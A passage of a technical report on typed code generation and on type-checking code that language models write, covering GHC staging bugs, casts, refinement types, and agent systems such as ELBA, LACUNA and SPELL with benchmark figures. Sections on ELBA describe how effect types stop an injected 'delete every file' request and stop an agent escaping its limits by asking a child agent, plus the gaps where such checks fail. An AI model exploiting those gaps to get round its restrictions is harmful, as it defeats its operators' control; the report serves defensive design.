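The type of `power` supplies the dictionary while the generator runs, but the multiplication that needs it is in the generated code. GHC cannot copy a dictionary from one stage to the next, because it consists mostly of functions. GHC 8.10.1 accepts `power` anyway, and the problem appears only when someone splices the result. If `power5` has the type Int → Int, the splice works, because GHC finds the top-level dictionary for Int. With the general type shown above, GHC reports that it has no `Num a`, although the type signature provides one. An author could therefore test `power` on integers, publish it, and leave the error for a user to find.

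GHC 8.10.1 also rejects some valid programs. It hides all of a signature's constraints inside a top-level splice, even when the splice contains only a quotation, as in `$(⟨compare⟩)`. The splice and the quotation cancel, so the code needs the constraint at the same level where the signature supplies it.

Pickering and colleagues propose a new constraint, `CodeC (Num a)`, which means that `Num a` will be available at the next stage. The generator then receives code for the dictionary instead of the dictionary itself and can splice it next to the multiplication. When `power` has this constraint, both versions of `power5` work. GHC 8.10.1 dates from 2020, so a current release may behave differently. Compiling `power5` at both types is a quick way to check.

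Other gaps exist because languages deliberately let programmers bypass type checking. OCaml's `Obj.magic` treats a value of any type as a value of any other type, without checking or changing it. The quotation ⟨Obj.magic "hello" + 1⟩ therefore has type ⟨int⟩, and running it does arithmetic on the memory address of a string. Scala's `asInstanceOf` also lets the programmer assert a type, though a wrong conversion usually throws an exception. In Haskell, `unsafeCodeCoerce` turns an untyped syntax tree into typed code of whatever type the programmer claims, and GHC finds a false claim only when it type-checks the program after splicing.

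Some interfaces for building syntax trees bypass typed quotations. In Scala 3, a macro can use the reflection interface to build an expression as a tree of type `Term`, regardless of the expression's own type. To get typed code back, the macro calls a method such as `asExprOf[Int]`, which checks the tree's type when the macro runs and fails if the type does not match. OCaml's preprocessor extensions work on a similar untyped tree, and the compiler checks the result afterwards. These checks usually stop ill-typed code from running, but they apply to individual outputs, so errors appear only when the generator is used.

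Languages provide casts and similar features for programs that their type systems can't express, so upgrading the compiler will not remove this gap in the guarantee. A team that relies on the soundness theorem has to keep these features out of its generators and the libraries they depend on, or review each use.

### Stating more about the generated code

A refinement type is an ordinary type with a logical condition attached, so {v : int | v > 0} is the type of positive whole numbers. (Refined environment classifiers, despite the name, are a separate idea.) A staged language with refinement types could give the power generator this type:

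```
spow : {n : int | n ≥ 0} → ⟨{x : int | x > 0} → {v : int | v > 0}⟩
```

The argument type rejects `spow (-1)`, and the rest of the type requires the generated function to return a positive number when given one. The base case ⟨1⟩ satisfies this condition, and multiplying by a positive x preserves it. The faulty base case ⟨0⟩ fails because 0 is not positive. But a base case of ⟨2⟩ passes, even though every generated function then returns twice the right answer.

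Refinement checkers usually pass the conditions to an automatic solver, which saves the programmer work but limits what the conditions can express. Solvers handle comparisons and addition well, but would normally need help to prove that a loop computes the nth power. *Refinement-Types Driven Development* (2025) cites refinement systems for Haskell, Rust and web applications, and a 2025 paper by Gamboa and colleagues on what makes such types hard to use. The systems it cites check ordinary programs, so the staged example above is only an illustration.

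A dependent type can mention a value directly. If `Vec n` is the type of lists containing exactly n numbers, a generator for the dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, could have the type:

```
dot : (n : int) → ⟨Vec n → Vec n → int⟩
```

The code that `dot 3` returns accepts only lists of length 3. If the generator's loop runs one step too far, the generated code would read a fourth entry, so the checker rejects the generator. A generator that starts the sum from 1 instead of 0 still passes, because the type constrains only the lengths. Dependent types can also express the requirement that the answer be correct, but the programmer then usually has to write a proof that the checker can verify.

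The checker must also decide when two types are equal, which can require arithmetic. For example, it has to recognise that `Vec (2+1)` and `Vec 3` are the same type. Staging complicates this further. In the type of `dot`, n is known when the generator runs, but the lists of length n exist only when the generated code runs. *A Dependently Typed Multi-Stage Calculus* therefore adds type equality rules specifically for values that persist across stages, and describes these rules as key to writing practical generators with dependent types.

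A program logic leaves the types alone and lets the programmer prove statements about a program separately. Berger and Tratt (2014), in *Program Logics for Homogeneous Generative Run-Time Meta-Programming*, developed the first one for languages that generate and run code. A statement in their logic has a condition that holds before a program runs and one that holds for its result, and it also asserts that the program finishes. Their power generator, in this report's notation, is:

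```
let rec power n =
  if n <= 0 then ⟨fun x → 1⟩
  else let ⟨q⟩ = power (n-1) in ⟨fun x → x * q x⟩
```

Here `let ⟨q⟩ = …` binds q to the contents of a piece of code. The specification is that for every n ≥ 0, `power n` returns code which, when run, yields a function that maps every x to xⁿ. The proof is by induction on n. For n = 0, the function returns 1, which is x⁰. For larger n, if the code from the previous step computes xⁿ⁻¹, then x * q x is xⁿ. The proof would fail if the base case returned 0 instead.

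This specification excludes the faulty generator and every other incorrect one, for all n. Berger and Tratt also show that, given the necessary facts about arithmetic, the logic can prove any true statement it can express. Parts of a program that do not generate code need only the ordinary logic. Berger and Tratt note that checking only a generator's output would discard what is known about its input, such as the fact that the output for 7 should compute x⁷.

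Proving what generated code computes takes a lot of work. Berger and Tratt write their proofs by hand and need twelve steps to show that inserting the code 1 + 2 into ⟨x + 3⟩ gives code for 6. Their language has no mutable state and can run only closed code. Quoted code may mention a variable that `let ⟨q⟩ = …` binds, but not the argument of a surrounding function, so the power generator has to produce a chain of function calls instead of a single product.

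In a language like Tan and Wei's, programmers could avoid much of this work by proving in an ordinary logic that the plain power function returns xⁿ. The erasure theorem would then extend the result to all the generated code. Someone still has to specify xⁿ as the goal, and a checker can't determine whether that is the function the user needed.

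## Where a language model can stand in a staged system

So far, a person has written each generator and a type checker has accepted it. A language model could instead write the generator, write each piece of code directly in place of the generator, or assemble code from operations that a person has prepared. The generation theorem, by which a well-typed generator produces only well-typed code, gives a different guarantee in each case.

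Suppose a company receives invoices from 1,000 suppliers as lines of text, and every supplier has its own format. Two of the lines might be:

```
1042;2026-03-01;1250        number, date, amount in cents
12.50,Main Street,1042      amount in dollars, address, number
```

The company needs a parser for each format. Each parser has type string → record. It reads a line and returns a record of two whole numbers, the invoice number and the amount in cents.

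### The model writes the generator

Four values are enough to describe each format: the separator, the column of the invoice number, the column of the amount, and whether the amount is in dollars. The company asks the model for a generator that turns a description into a parser, and the model produces this:

```
let make_parser f =
  ⟨fun line →
     let cells = split $(lift f.separator) line in
     { number = to_int (nth cells $(lift f.number_column));
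       cents  = $(if f.in_dollars
                  then ⟨dollars_to_cents (nth cells $(lift f.amount_column))⟩
                  else ⟨to_int (nth cells $(lift f.amount_column))⟩) }⟩
```

Here `lift` turns a known value into code, and `nth` picks a cell from the line, counting from 0. For the supplier on Main Street the generated code is:

```
fun line →
  let cells = split "," line in
  { number = to_int (nth cells 2);
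    cents  = dollars_to_cents (nth cells 0) }
```

The type checker gives `make_parser` the type format → ⟨string → record⟩. That one check covers all 1,000 formats and any later format that the same four values can describe. It also covers the branch for dollars, even if no supplier uses dollars yet. The theorem depends only on the text of the generator, so it holds even though a model wrote the generator.

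The guarantee has conditions. The company has to state the type itself, because a model that also chose the type could write a generator of type format → ⟨string → string⟩, which would also pass the type checker. The checker has to reject casts such as `Obj.magic`. The generator is also model-written code, and in an ML-style language its type does not stop it from deleting files or looping forever, so it needs a sandbox as much as the parsers do.

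A well-typed generator can still make every parser wrong. If the model writes `f.amount_column` where it should write `f.number_column`, every parser takes the invoice number from the amount column. The parser for Main Street stops with an error, because `to_int` cannot read "12.50", but the one for the first supplier returns 1250 as the invoice number without an error. A mistake like this is easy to find, because a test on almost any supplier reveals it and a person can read the whole generator in a minute. Mistakes in the 1,000 descriptions are harder to find, and a model that fills them in from sample lines could pick the wrong column in any of them.

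*The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models in compilers, draws the same line between a model that translates code directly and a model that writes a program to do the translating. It favours the written program on grounds of trust, because people can inspect it, verify it and reuse it. (The survey calls this "LLM as generator", which is the opposite of the usage here.)

### The model is the generator

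The company could instead send the model each format in turn and ask for a parser. The model is then the generator, and the theorem does not apply to it. The software that runs the model takes text and returns text, so even if a type checker accepts it, its type is only string → string. The company needs a generator of type string → ⟨string → record⟩.

A small typed program can bridge the gap:

```
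let rec ask description =
  match check (model description) with
  | Some parser → parser
  | None        → ask description
```

The function `check` reads the model's text, type-checks it as a program of type string → record, and returns the resulting code, or `None` if the text fails. The function `ask` has the type string → ⟨string → record⟩, so the theorem covers it. But the guarantee comes entirely from `check`, which must run again for every parser. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that `ask` will finish, because the model could fail every time.

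*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents ELBA, a system built in Haskell that type-checks each program a model writes before running it and returns any type error to the model. *Quasar* (2025) describes a language for agents' code in which the model writes a restricted form of Python and a compiler translates it. The compiler's error messages go back to the model before the code runs, so an attempt that fails to compile cannot have side effects. Each extra call to the model takes time, though.

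Mistakes are independent here. One parser might read "12.5" as 125 cents because it deletes the dot, while the other 999 are fine. A wrong parser harms one supplier's data, but testing it reveals little about the rest, and nobody is likely to read 1,000 programs. Each program can also have any side effect the language and its types allow.

### The model combines prepared operations

The company's programmers could write a few code-building operations and let the model do nothing except combine them:

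```
column  : int → part string
whole   : part string → part int
dollars : part string → part int
parser  : string → part int → part int → ⟨string → record⟩
```

A `part t` is a recipe for code that reads a t out of a line. Behind the scenes it is a function from ⟨string list⟩, code for the line's cells, to ⟨t⟩, and two of the operations look like this:

```
let column i  = fun cells → ⟨nth $cells $(lift i)⟩
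let dollars p = fun cells → ⟨dollars_to_cents $(p cells)⟩
```

The library hides this definition, so the only way to get a part is to call an operation. For Main Street the model's whole answer is one line:

```
parser "," (whole (column 2)) (dollars (column 0))
```

This line is a small generator, so the theorem covers it. The model has no quotation marks for writing its own code, and no casts or file operations. It can still write ill-typed combinations such as `whole (whole (column 2))`, which the type checker rejects because `whole` needs a part that yields text. Each combination therefore needs a short check, and the checker must refuse anything other than these four operations and plain values. Constrained decoding, which blocks invalid text while the model writes, could prevent ill-typed combinations.

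The mistakes the model can still make are choosing the wrong column, the wrong separator, or `whole` in place of `dollars`. The restriction also prevents the model from writing parsers that need other operations. If a supplier puts the number and the amount in one column, as in "1042/12.50", no combination of the existing operations gives the right parser until a programmer adds another.

Languages with this design already exist. According to *Gradual Metaprogramming* (2025), T-LINQ, a language for building database queries, guarantees before a program runs that every query the program generates is well-formed SQL. Zhou and colleagues hide a definition in the same way for a different purpose. In their bibliography example, a model's program can obtain a trusted entry only by fetching it from the DBLP database of computer science papers, so it cannot write an invented entry to the file.

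The quality of the operations may matter more than the choice of model. *DSL-Bench* (2026) tested models on 18 domain-specific languages, small languages for a single kind of task. Differences between languages accounted for 76.99% of the variation in the programs' pass rates, and differences between models for 7.86%. The figures don't show which features make a language easy for a model, but they suggest that a badly designed set of operations would lower pass rates more than a weaker model would.

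The counts for the invoice example are below. In all three cases the company also relies on the type checker being correct.

| | Model writes the generator | Model writes each parser | Model combines operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type checks for 1,000 formats | 1 | 1,000, plus one for each retry | 4 operations, then 1,000 one-line combinations |
| Work for one more format | a new description | another request and another check | another combination and another check |
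| Whom the company trusts to get the meaning right | the model once, and whoever writes the descriptions | the model 1,000 times | the programmers, and the model's choice of operations 1,000 times |
| What one well-typed mistake can do | misread every supplier | misread one supplier | misread one supplier |
| Side effects a bad answer could include | any that the language allows | any that the language allows | none, if the operations have none |

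In this example, the typed generator seems best if the formats fit a common description, and the prepared operations seem best if they almost fit one. Asking for each parser separately makes sense when the formats have little in common or the company needs only a few of them.

### Agents that write generators unprompted

Some agents write a generator without being told to. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six agents on 80 short problems, such as adding two integers or sorting a list, in each of four deliberately strange languages. Brainfuck programs use eight symbols to move along a tape of numbers and change them one step at a time. Befunge-98 programs are grids of characters that the computer reads in any direction. Whitespace programs use only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare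 programs look like plays. The agents were Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 at "xhigh" reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 mini, and Kimi K2.5. Each could run code without limit and submit three answers per problem, and an answer had to pass six hidden tests.

On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated the solution in the target language. Opus 4.6 switched to this method on the fourth Brainfuck problem, which asks for the sum of two integers. Its handwritten 1,884-byte program failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python library that tracks the current tape position and names the cells. The 24,500-byte program it generated with this library passed, and the agent kept using the library for the rest of the session.

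Sharma and colleagues then forbade generators, and in a separate experiment they prescribed the language in which the agents had to write them. These are the numbers of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| Generators in Python | 64 | 79 |
| Generators in JavaScript | 63 | 77 |
| Generators in Rust | 55 | 79 |
| No generators | 27 | 29 |

Scores also dropped sharply on Befunge-98. Sharma and colleagues enforced the ban by taking away the agents' access to the shell, which also kept them from using it for other things, such as running test scripts. That loss may explain some of the drop, but it seems unlikely to explain all of a fall from 79 to 29. The result probably doesn't carry over to languages that models write fluently. Both models now have successors, which may be better at writing Brainfuck directly.

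None of these generators was typed in the sense of this report. Their helper functions add pieces of text to a string. To write a loop, a helper emits `[`, then the body, then `]` in separate steps, and if the agent forgets the last step, the output has an unmatched bracket. This is the same kind of error as the missing parenthesis in the string-based power generator. Rust's type checker treats the Brainfuck program as text, whether or not its brackets match. The agents found such mistakes by running the output. Sharma and colleagues call the host language "a typed scaffolding layer", but they mean the named cells, flags and digit arrays that it provides. Brainfuck itself has no types, so a code type for it could guarantee little more than matching brackets and a known position on the tape.

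The agents also gained little from checking once and generating often. The program that generates the answer to the addition problem takes no input and produces one output. What they reused was the library, and a further experiment shows how much that was worth. Weaker agents received either written advice based on the strong agents' methods or that advice plus a small library of helpers:

| Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
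|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

For two of the three agents, this supports giving a model prepared operations. It does not test confining the model to them, because the agents could edit or ignore the library.

Nobody appears to have run the corresponding experiment with typed staging, and no preprint since 2025 seems to measure how well language models write MetaOCaml, typed Template Haskell or Scala 3 quotations. Recent papers on these languages are mostly theoretical, such as the comparison of scope checks by Lee and colleagues. The results from Python, JavaScript and Rust are a weak guide because models have seen far less MetaOCaml than any of these, and they must also keep track of levels in a staged program. Opus 4.6 did worst with Rust, the only one of the three whose compiler checks types, but a difference of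 nine problems could be chance, and Rust is difficult in other ways.

### When the model's output is the next program

In an ordinary agent, a fixed loop carries out the model's requests and decides what the model reads next. O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, proposes removing this loop and treating whatever the model writes as the program that decides what happens next. In this report's notation, the core of the design is:

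```
self_call prefix = run (model prefix)
```

The model completes the text in `prefix`, and the system runs the completed text as a program. That program can call tools, compute, and use `self_call` again with a new prefix of its own choosing. (O'Connor writes `eval` for `run`.)

O'Connor proves that this gives the model complete control over the next step. Think of the agent's state as a program that has paused to wait for the model, and start from this one:

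```
let c = model q in run c
```

The model can reply with ⟨P⟩, where P is any other paused program in the language. Since `run ⟨P⟩` equals P, the agent is then in state P. One reply can therefore put the agent in any state the language can express. An ordinary agent can move to only a limited set of next states, because control always returns to the same loop.

To try this, O'Connor designed SPELL, a dialect of Lisp. A SPELL program is also the text that the model reads on its next turn, so every turn runs the earlier text again. Without some protection, a file operation from the first turn would repeat on every later one. SPELL prevents this with quotation, which Lisp writes as a single quote mark:

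```
(quine completion (eval (do
  (quine prompt "List the files.")
  '(!call-now files (io/ls "."))
  (def files ["README.md" "data.csv"])
  '(!call-now text (io/read-lines "README.md")))))
```

The `quine` on the first line gives the program access to its own source code. The `do` block runs its lines in order and returns the value of the last one, and nothing inside the block can directly cause outside effects. The last line is a quotation, so its value is a piece of code, and `eval` runs that code with access to the tools. The earlier quotation, which listed the files, ran on the previous turn. It is no longer last, so it stays in the text as data and does not run again.

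Models could use SPELL without being trained on it. O'Connor compared it with Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, using GPT-5.4 in both. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 1.1, at high reasoning effort, SPELL solved 40 of 80 tasks and Codex solved 43 at about twice the cost. On SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real software issues, both solved about 57% of 300 tasks at medium effort, but Codex solved more at high effort. On AppWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, SPELL scored 42.1% and Codex scored 63.2%. The models seldom used the freedom SPELL gave them, and most of their programs imitated the ordinary loop, with one call to the model per turn, though they did discard old tool results to save space.

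O'Connor mentions MetaML as a language that adds type safety and strict scoping to code generated at run time. SPELL's quotations have no code types, so it lacks this type safety. Its scoping is strict in that each new program starts in a fresh environment and cannot see or change the variables of the program that called it. But if a function uses a name that it does not define, SPELL looks the name up where the program calls the function, whereas MetaML's renaming ties each name to the place where the programmer wrote it. Errors appear only when the program runs. SPELL then repairs simple ones, such as a missing prefix on a library function, and otherwise shows the model the error and lets it continue. Safety depends on which groups of tools the user makes available.

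A type check could go between the model and `run`, as `check` does for the parsers. But O'Connor counts any part of the surrounding software that limits which states the model can reach next as a fixed policy, and that includes any useful type check. Zhou and colleagues accept this limit in ELBA, where a model-written program can call the model again and the type checker requires the new program to be at least as restricted as the one that called it.

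## Checking model-written code against an expected type before it runs

The function `check` in the invoice example compared every parser with one fixed type, string → record, but an agent writes a different program at each step of a task. The place where a program's result goes determines which names the program may use and what it must return. This problem first arose in programming editors, with code that a person had not finished writing. The solution was the typed hole, a gap in a program for which the editor records the type of the missing code and the names it may use.

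### Holes in an editor

A compiler normally gives no meaning to an unfinished program, and programs are unfinished much of the time. *Hazelnut* (Omar, Voysey and colleagues, 2016) cites 1,460 hours of Eclipse editor logs in which 44.2% of the recorded states did not parse. Hazelnut is a small editor language in which every state has a type, because holes stand for the missing parts. If the programmer writes something of the wrong type, the editor keeps it inside a hole until the programmer fixes it.

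Some compilers also recognize holes, which are placeholders for missing code. If a Haskell programmer writes `sum (map invoice _)`, GHC stops with a message that gives the type the underscore needs, here a list of invoice numbers, along with the variables in scope. GHC also has an option to compile the program anyway and raise an exception if execution reaches the hole.

*Live Functional Programming with Typed Holes* (Omar, Voysey and colleagues, 2018) describes a third behaviour, implemented in the programming environment Hazel, which evaluates everything around the hole. In the paper's example, a teacher writing a function for weighted grades has typed `30.0*hw +` and nothing after the plus sign. For a student with a homework grade of 88, Hazel shows 2640.0 plus a hole, which is enough for the teacher to see that the weight should have been 0.30. Hazel also stores the values that the variables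 had when it reached the hole, so it can resume from there once the programmer fills the hole. A hole stored with those values closely resembles a construct in contextual modal type theory, the theory behind contextual types.

*Statically Contextualizing Large Language Models with Typed Holes* (Blinn, Li et al., 2024) describes using a language model to fill holes in Hazel programs. In one example, a painting program, the programmer has written only the header of an update function, with `??` for its body. The language server, the part of the environment that supplies type information, finds that the hole needs a function from (Model, Action) to Model. It looks up the definitions of Model and Action, then the types those definitions mention, and so on down to basic types. It also selects up to ten values in scope whose types could help build the result, such as a function that clears the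 grid.

All of this goes to GPT-4 as text. Without it, the model invented plausible actions that the program did not have. Blinn and colleagues found the type definitions particularly helpful. They also had to teach the model Hazel in the prompt, because its training data contained little Hazel code. If the completion contains syntax or type errors, the server sends them back to the model, at most twice. The programmer then reads the code and presses Tab to accept it.

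### LACUNA fills a hole while the program runs

Two systems that appeared in May 2026 remove the programmer who presses Tab. In LACUNA, which extends Scala 3, a hole is part of a finished program, and a model fills it when execution gets there. Here is an example with the invoices from earlier:

```
def invoice(id: Int): Int = …          // amount in cents
val march = List(1042, 1043, 1051)
val total = agent[Int]("add up the March invoices")
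```

Scala writes type arguments in square brackets, so `agent[Int]` is a hole that needs a whole number. The program compiles with the hole still open. LACUNA then handles the call as follows:

1. During the original compilation, an extra phase after type checking adds three hidden arguments to the call. They hold the variables in scope, the expected type written out as text, and the text of the surrounding code with a marker where the call stands.
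2. When execution reaches the call, LACUNA sends the task and this context to the model. The model returns Scala source text, for example `march.map(invoice).sum`, which looks up every invoice in the list and adds the amounts.
3. LACUNA parses the text and puts it where the marker was, so the last line becomes `val total = march.map(invoice).sum`.
4. A fresh run of the same compiler, with the same settings, checks the result.
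5. If the code passes, the program loads it and runs it with the actual `march` and `invoice`. If it fails, the compiler's messages go into the next prompt and the model tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

The first step is necessary because a compiled Scala program doesn't keep the names of its local variables. Python keeps them in a dictionary, so `eval` can look them up at any time, but it checks nothing before running the code.

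Step 3 inserts the new code into the surrounding code as text, much as the string-based power generator did. The safety comes from step 4, which checks the two together. LACUNA therefore belongs with the systems that check each output, such as untyped Template Haskell, but it checks while the program is running and sends the error message to the model that wrote the code.

If the expected type is a record with a name, a year of birth and a field of study, the model cannot leave out the year or write it as text, although it can still supply the wrong year. Scala can also forbid `null`, its placeholder for a missing value, where the type is `String`, so a model that returns `null` for an unknown customer has to try again. If an invoice can be paid, unpaid or disputed, the compiler rejects a snippet that handles only the first two cases.

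### One bad line stops the whole snippet

The compiler reads all of a snippet before any of it runs, which matters when the snippet changes something. Suppose a program keeps an account balance of 500 and asks the model to subtract a payment of 120 and a fee of 20. The model writes:

```
balance = balance - 120
balance = balance - "20"
```

The second line subtracts text from a number. In Python, the first line would run and reduce the balance to 380, and the second would then raise an error. An agent that fixed the second line and ran the snippet again would subtract the payment twice and leave a balance of 240 instead of 360.

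LACUNA's compiler rejects the whole snippet because of the second line, so the first assignment does not run and the balance stays at 500. The corrected snippet starts from that balance and gives 360. The model can retry safely without checking how much of its last attempt ran.

This protection covers only mistakes the compiler can detect. If both lines type-check but the second calls a bank's server that doesn't respond, the first has already taken effect. ELBA, the other system, has the same limit. Zhou and colleagues retry automatically after type errors, which occur before any tool call, but leave the program to handle runtime errors.

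### ELBA checks against a list of definitions

In LACUNA the position of the call decides which names the model may use. In ELBA, which is a Haskell library, the programmer passes them as an argument:

```
agent : Defs → Prompt → t
```

`Defs` is a list of functions and types, and `Prompt` is the request. The result type t can be anything, and the code around the call determines it. If `invoice` looks up amounts in a table already in memory, a programmer could write:

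```
agent [invoice] "add up invoices 1042, 1043 and 1051" :: Int
```

ELBA gives the model the prompt, the definitions and the type Int, and the model returns a Haskell expression e. ELBA then checks this judgment, in which the only variables are the listed definitions:

```
Γ_defs ⊢ e : Int
```

If e fails, GHC's message goes back to the model. Otherwise the Haskell interpreter runs it.

The programmer often does not need to write the type. If the program sorts the results of several agent calls by date, Haskell infers that each call must return a date, and ELBA passes this type to the model. The inferred type resolves the ambiguity in a prompt that only asks the model to parse some text, which could hold a date, a time or a duration, but it would not determine whether 03/04 is in March or April. As in Hazel, the type serves as both an instruction and a test.

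The generated code may also use Prelude, Haskell's basic library, which includes a function for writing files. In Haskell, any program that reads or writes files has a type beginning with IO, so an expected type without IO prevents the code from using that function. Zhou and colleagues describe an AI calculator on a public website whose expected type is Int. If a visitor asks it to delete every file on the server and then compute a factorial, the model may well write a program that does so, but ELBA rejects the program because it has an IO type. Programmers can also define types that permit only some effects.

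### What both systems share with contextual types

Each system gives the model and the checker what a contextual type contains, the permitted names and the type of the result. In the invoice example, the two holes have these types:

```
LACUNA    □(invoice : int → int, march : int list, … ⊢ int)
ELBA      □(invoice : int → int ⊢ int)
```

The dots stand for everything else visible at the LACUNA call. The programmer never writes this list, and it grows whenever someone adds a definition nearby. If a colleague puts a function `deleteInvoice` in the same file, the model's code can call it from the hole. The list for ELBA's hole changes only when someone edits it, which seems the safer default.

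LACUNA is more convenient for computing with data. The model's code can use the list `march` by name, however long it is, and each later hole can use the results of earlier ones. An ELBA program that delegates part of its work to a new model call has to pass its data in a string.

A Contextual MetaML program can store checked code such as `box (x * x)` and run it later. LACUNA and ELBA instead check the code while the program is running and execute it immediately, so the rest of the program receives a value of type t and never handles the code itself. That value can be a function. For example, the hole `agent[String => Record]` would give the company a parser for one supplier, which the program could apply to every line the supplier sends.

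### Agents that call agents

An agent usually has to see one result before it can decide on its next step, and a single generated program cannot wait for the model to read something. Both systems therefore let generated code contain further agent calls. For the March invoices, the model could first write:

```
val amounts = march.map(invoice)
agent[Int]("add up the March invoices")
```

The second line opens a new hole with the same task. The code that fills it can use `amounts` and everything the first hole could use. If one of the amounts is negative, the model might then write code to leave it out. Each round adds something to the scope, and the process ends when a snippet returns a whole number without calling the model again. Loops, parallel calls and delegation to a cheaper model become ordinary Scala control flow.

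In ELBA, the type of the surrounding program prevents an agent from escaping its restrictions by asking a second agent to do the forbidden thing. Suppose an agent's expected type is `BibIO`, which allows it only to search a database of papers and append entries to a bibliography file. If its program calls another agent, Haskell infers that the call must also have a `BibIO` type, since it is one step of a `BibIO` program. The parent could ask for a child with the broader type `IO`, but it could not run the result, because a `BibIO` program cannot contain an `IO` step. A parent can also give its child a narrower type, such as `Int`, which permits no effects.

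In LACUNA, the limit comes from scope. A nested hole can use the names available to its parent, plus whatever the parent's code has defined from them. To give the nested hole access to fewer names, the programmer wraps the call in a separate top-level function. The hole can then use that function's arguments and the file's top-level definitions, but not the caller's local variables.

Neither type system limits how long this goes on. The compiler cannot distinguish a hard task that needs fifty rounds from an agent that will never finish. LACUNA relies on caps on nesting depth and running time that the user must set, and a cap that is too low will stop a legitimate task.

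### Why the check is enough

Zhou and colleagues prove that adding agent calls to a typed language does not weaken what its types guarantee. They describe a program's behaviour by its traces, where a trace is the sequence of tool calls with visible effects that one execution makes, such as sending a message and then writing a file. A type guarantees a property if every trace of every program of that type has it. In Haskell, for instance, the type Int guarantees that no trace contains a tool call.

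Call the original language L, and call the extended language L_agent. The new operation is `agent n`, where n limits how deeply agent calls may nest. It returns either `Some` result of type t or `Nothing`, and it follows one rule:

```
agent (n+1) defs prompt   →   Some e      if the model returns e and Γ_defs ⊢ e : t
                          →   Nothing     otherwise
```

A call at depth 0 always returns `Nothing`. The theorem states that every property a type guarantees in L also holds for programs of that type in L_agent.

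The proof turns each program with agent calls into an ordinary program of L that behaves identically. It replaces `agent n` with a function `a n`, written entirely in L:

```
a 0     defs prompt  =  Nothing
a (n+1) defs prompt  =
  let e = (the model's reply) in
  if e has type t under defs
  then eval (e, with every agent m inside it replaced by a m)
  else Nothing
```

Here `eval` runs a checked program and returns its result wrapped in `Some`. The function `a` resembles `ask` from the invoice example, except that it stops after one failure and allows replies that call the model again. Those inner calls have a depth m of at most n, so `a (n+1)` depends only on `a` at smaller depths, and the definition is not circular.

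For example, suppose a call at depth 2 gets back a program that looks up invoice 1042 and asks another agent, at depth 1, to add up the rest. The function `a 2` checks this program, replaces the inner call with `a 1` and runs it. During that run, `a 1` receives `invoice 1043 + invoice 1051`, which contains no agent calls, so it only has to check the code and run it. Everything that runs is an ordinary, type-checked program of L.

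Each `a n` has the same type as the `agent n` it replaces, so the translated program has the same type as the original. Zhou and colleagues show by induction on the depth that the two programs also have the same traces. At depth 0 both return `Nothing`. At any greater depth both receive the same reply from the model and make the same decision about it, and any calls inside the reply run at smaller depths, where the traces are already known to match. Since the translated program belongs to L, its traces have every property that its type guarantees, and therefore the original's traces do too.

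The proof allows the model to be any computable function that takes a depth, some definitions and a prompt, and returns a program whose calls respect the depth limit. The theorem therefore holds for a weak model and for one following an attacker's instructions. The proof does assume that the model gives the same reply to the same request, which real models do not always do. Zhou and colleagues argue that this does not affect the properties they study, and suggest caching replies where it would matter.

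The stronger assumptions concern the language, whose type guarantees must hold for every program the checker accepts. Standard Haskell does not meet this requirement because the function `unsafePerformIO` can hide file operations inside a value of type Int. Safe Haskell, a restricted form of the language enabled by a compiler flag, leaves such functions out, so generated code has to stay within it. LACUNA similarly needs Scala's safe mode, because Scala code can otherwise look up methods by name at run time or start an external program without the type checker detecting it.

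The theorem also covers only what happens inside the language. The surrounding program, the loop that handles retries and the nested agents all have to be in Haskell. If a Python script pastes an agent's answer into a shell command, the types don't constrain what the command does. The theorem doesn't cover requests to the model either, because a trace records only tool calls. A program of type Int has no visible effects in this sense, but its prompt may have been sent to another company's server.

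### How often models write code that passes

LACUNA's designers tested the checker separately from any model, using about 400 cases in the Scala compiler's test suite. Each case pairs a program with a snippet that should either compile and produce a certain value or fail in a way common in agents' code. All the cases pass, which is evidence that the implementation works as intended on the mistakes its designers anticipated.

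LACUNA's designers then ran it on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of 830 difficult questions that an agent answers by searching a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the generated snippets. The agent needed an average of 0.7 retries per question, and about two-thirds of the questions needed none. It answered 27.1% of the questions correctly. The designers did not run an ordinary agent on the same questions, so these figures cannot support their conclusion that type checking does not reduce accuracy.

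τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, does allow a comparison. Both agents had the same tools, and the only one that wrote code was LACUNA's. The other made ordinary tool calls. The figures are percentages of tasks solved:

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, tool calls | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, LACUNA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, tool calls | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, LACUNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
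| Retail | 80.9 | 58.8 | 52.6 | 43.9 |
| Airline | 75.5 | 70.0 | 56.0 | 38.0 |
| Telecom | 100.0 | 88.6 | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| Telecom workflow | 95.4 | 83.3 | 21.1 | 24.6 |
| All 392 tasks | 90.0 | 76.0 | 33.2 | 29.1 |

DeepSeek scored 14 points lower with LACUNA than with tool calling, although the LACUNA paper describes the result as "on par". The difference is about 55 tasks, which is too many to be due to chance even though each task ran only once. On retail tasks the difference is 22 points.

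Rejected code probably explains part of the loss. The compiler rejected 22.4% of DeepSeek's retail snippets, and the model rewrote code 7.1 times per task. Snippets in a conversation are harder to get right because they combine the results of earlier calls with the company's rules. But the compiler rejected only 3.2% of Gemini's retail snippets, and Gemini still did worse on retail with LACUNA than with tool calls. The experiment also changes two things at once, since LACUNA's agent writes code and the compiler type-checks it. A third agent, writing unchecked Python with the same tools, would have shown which change hurts performance more.

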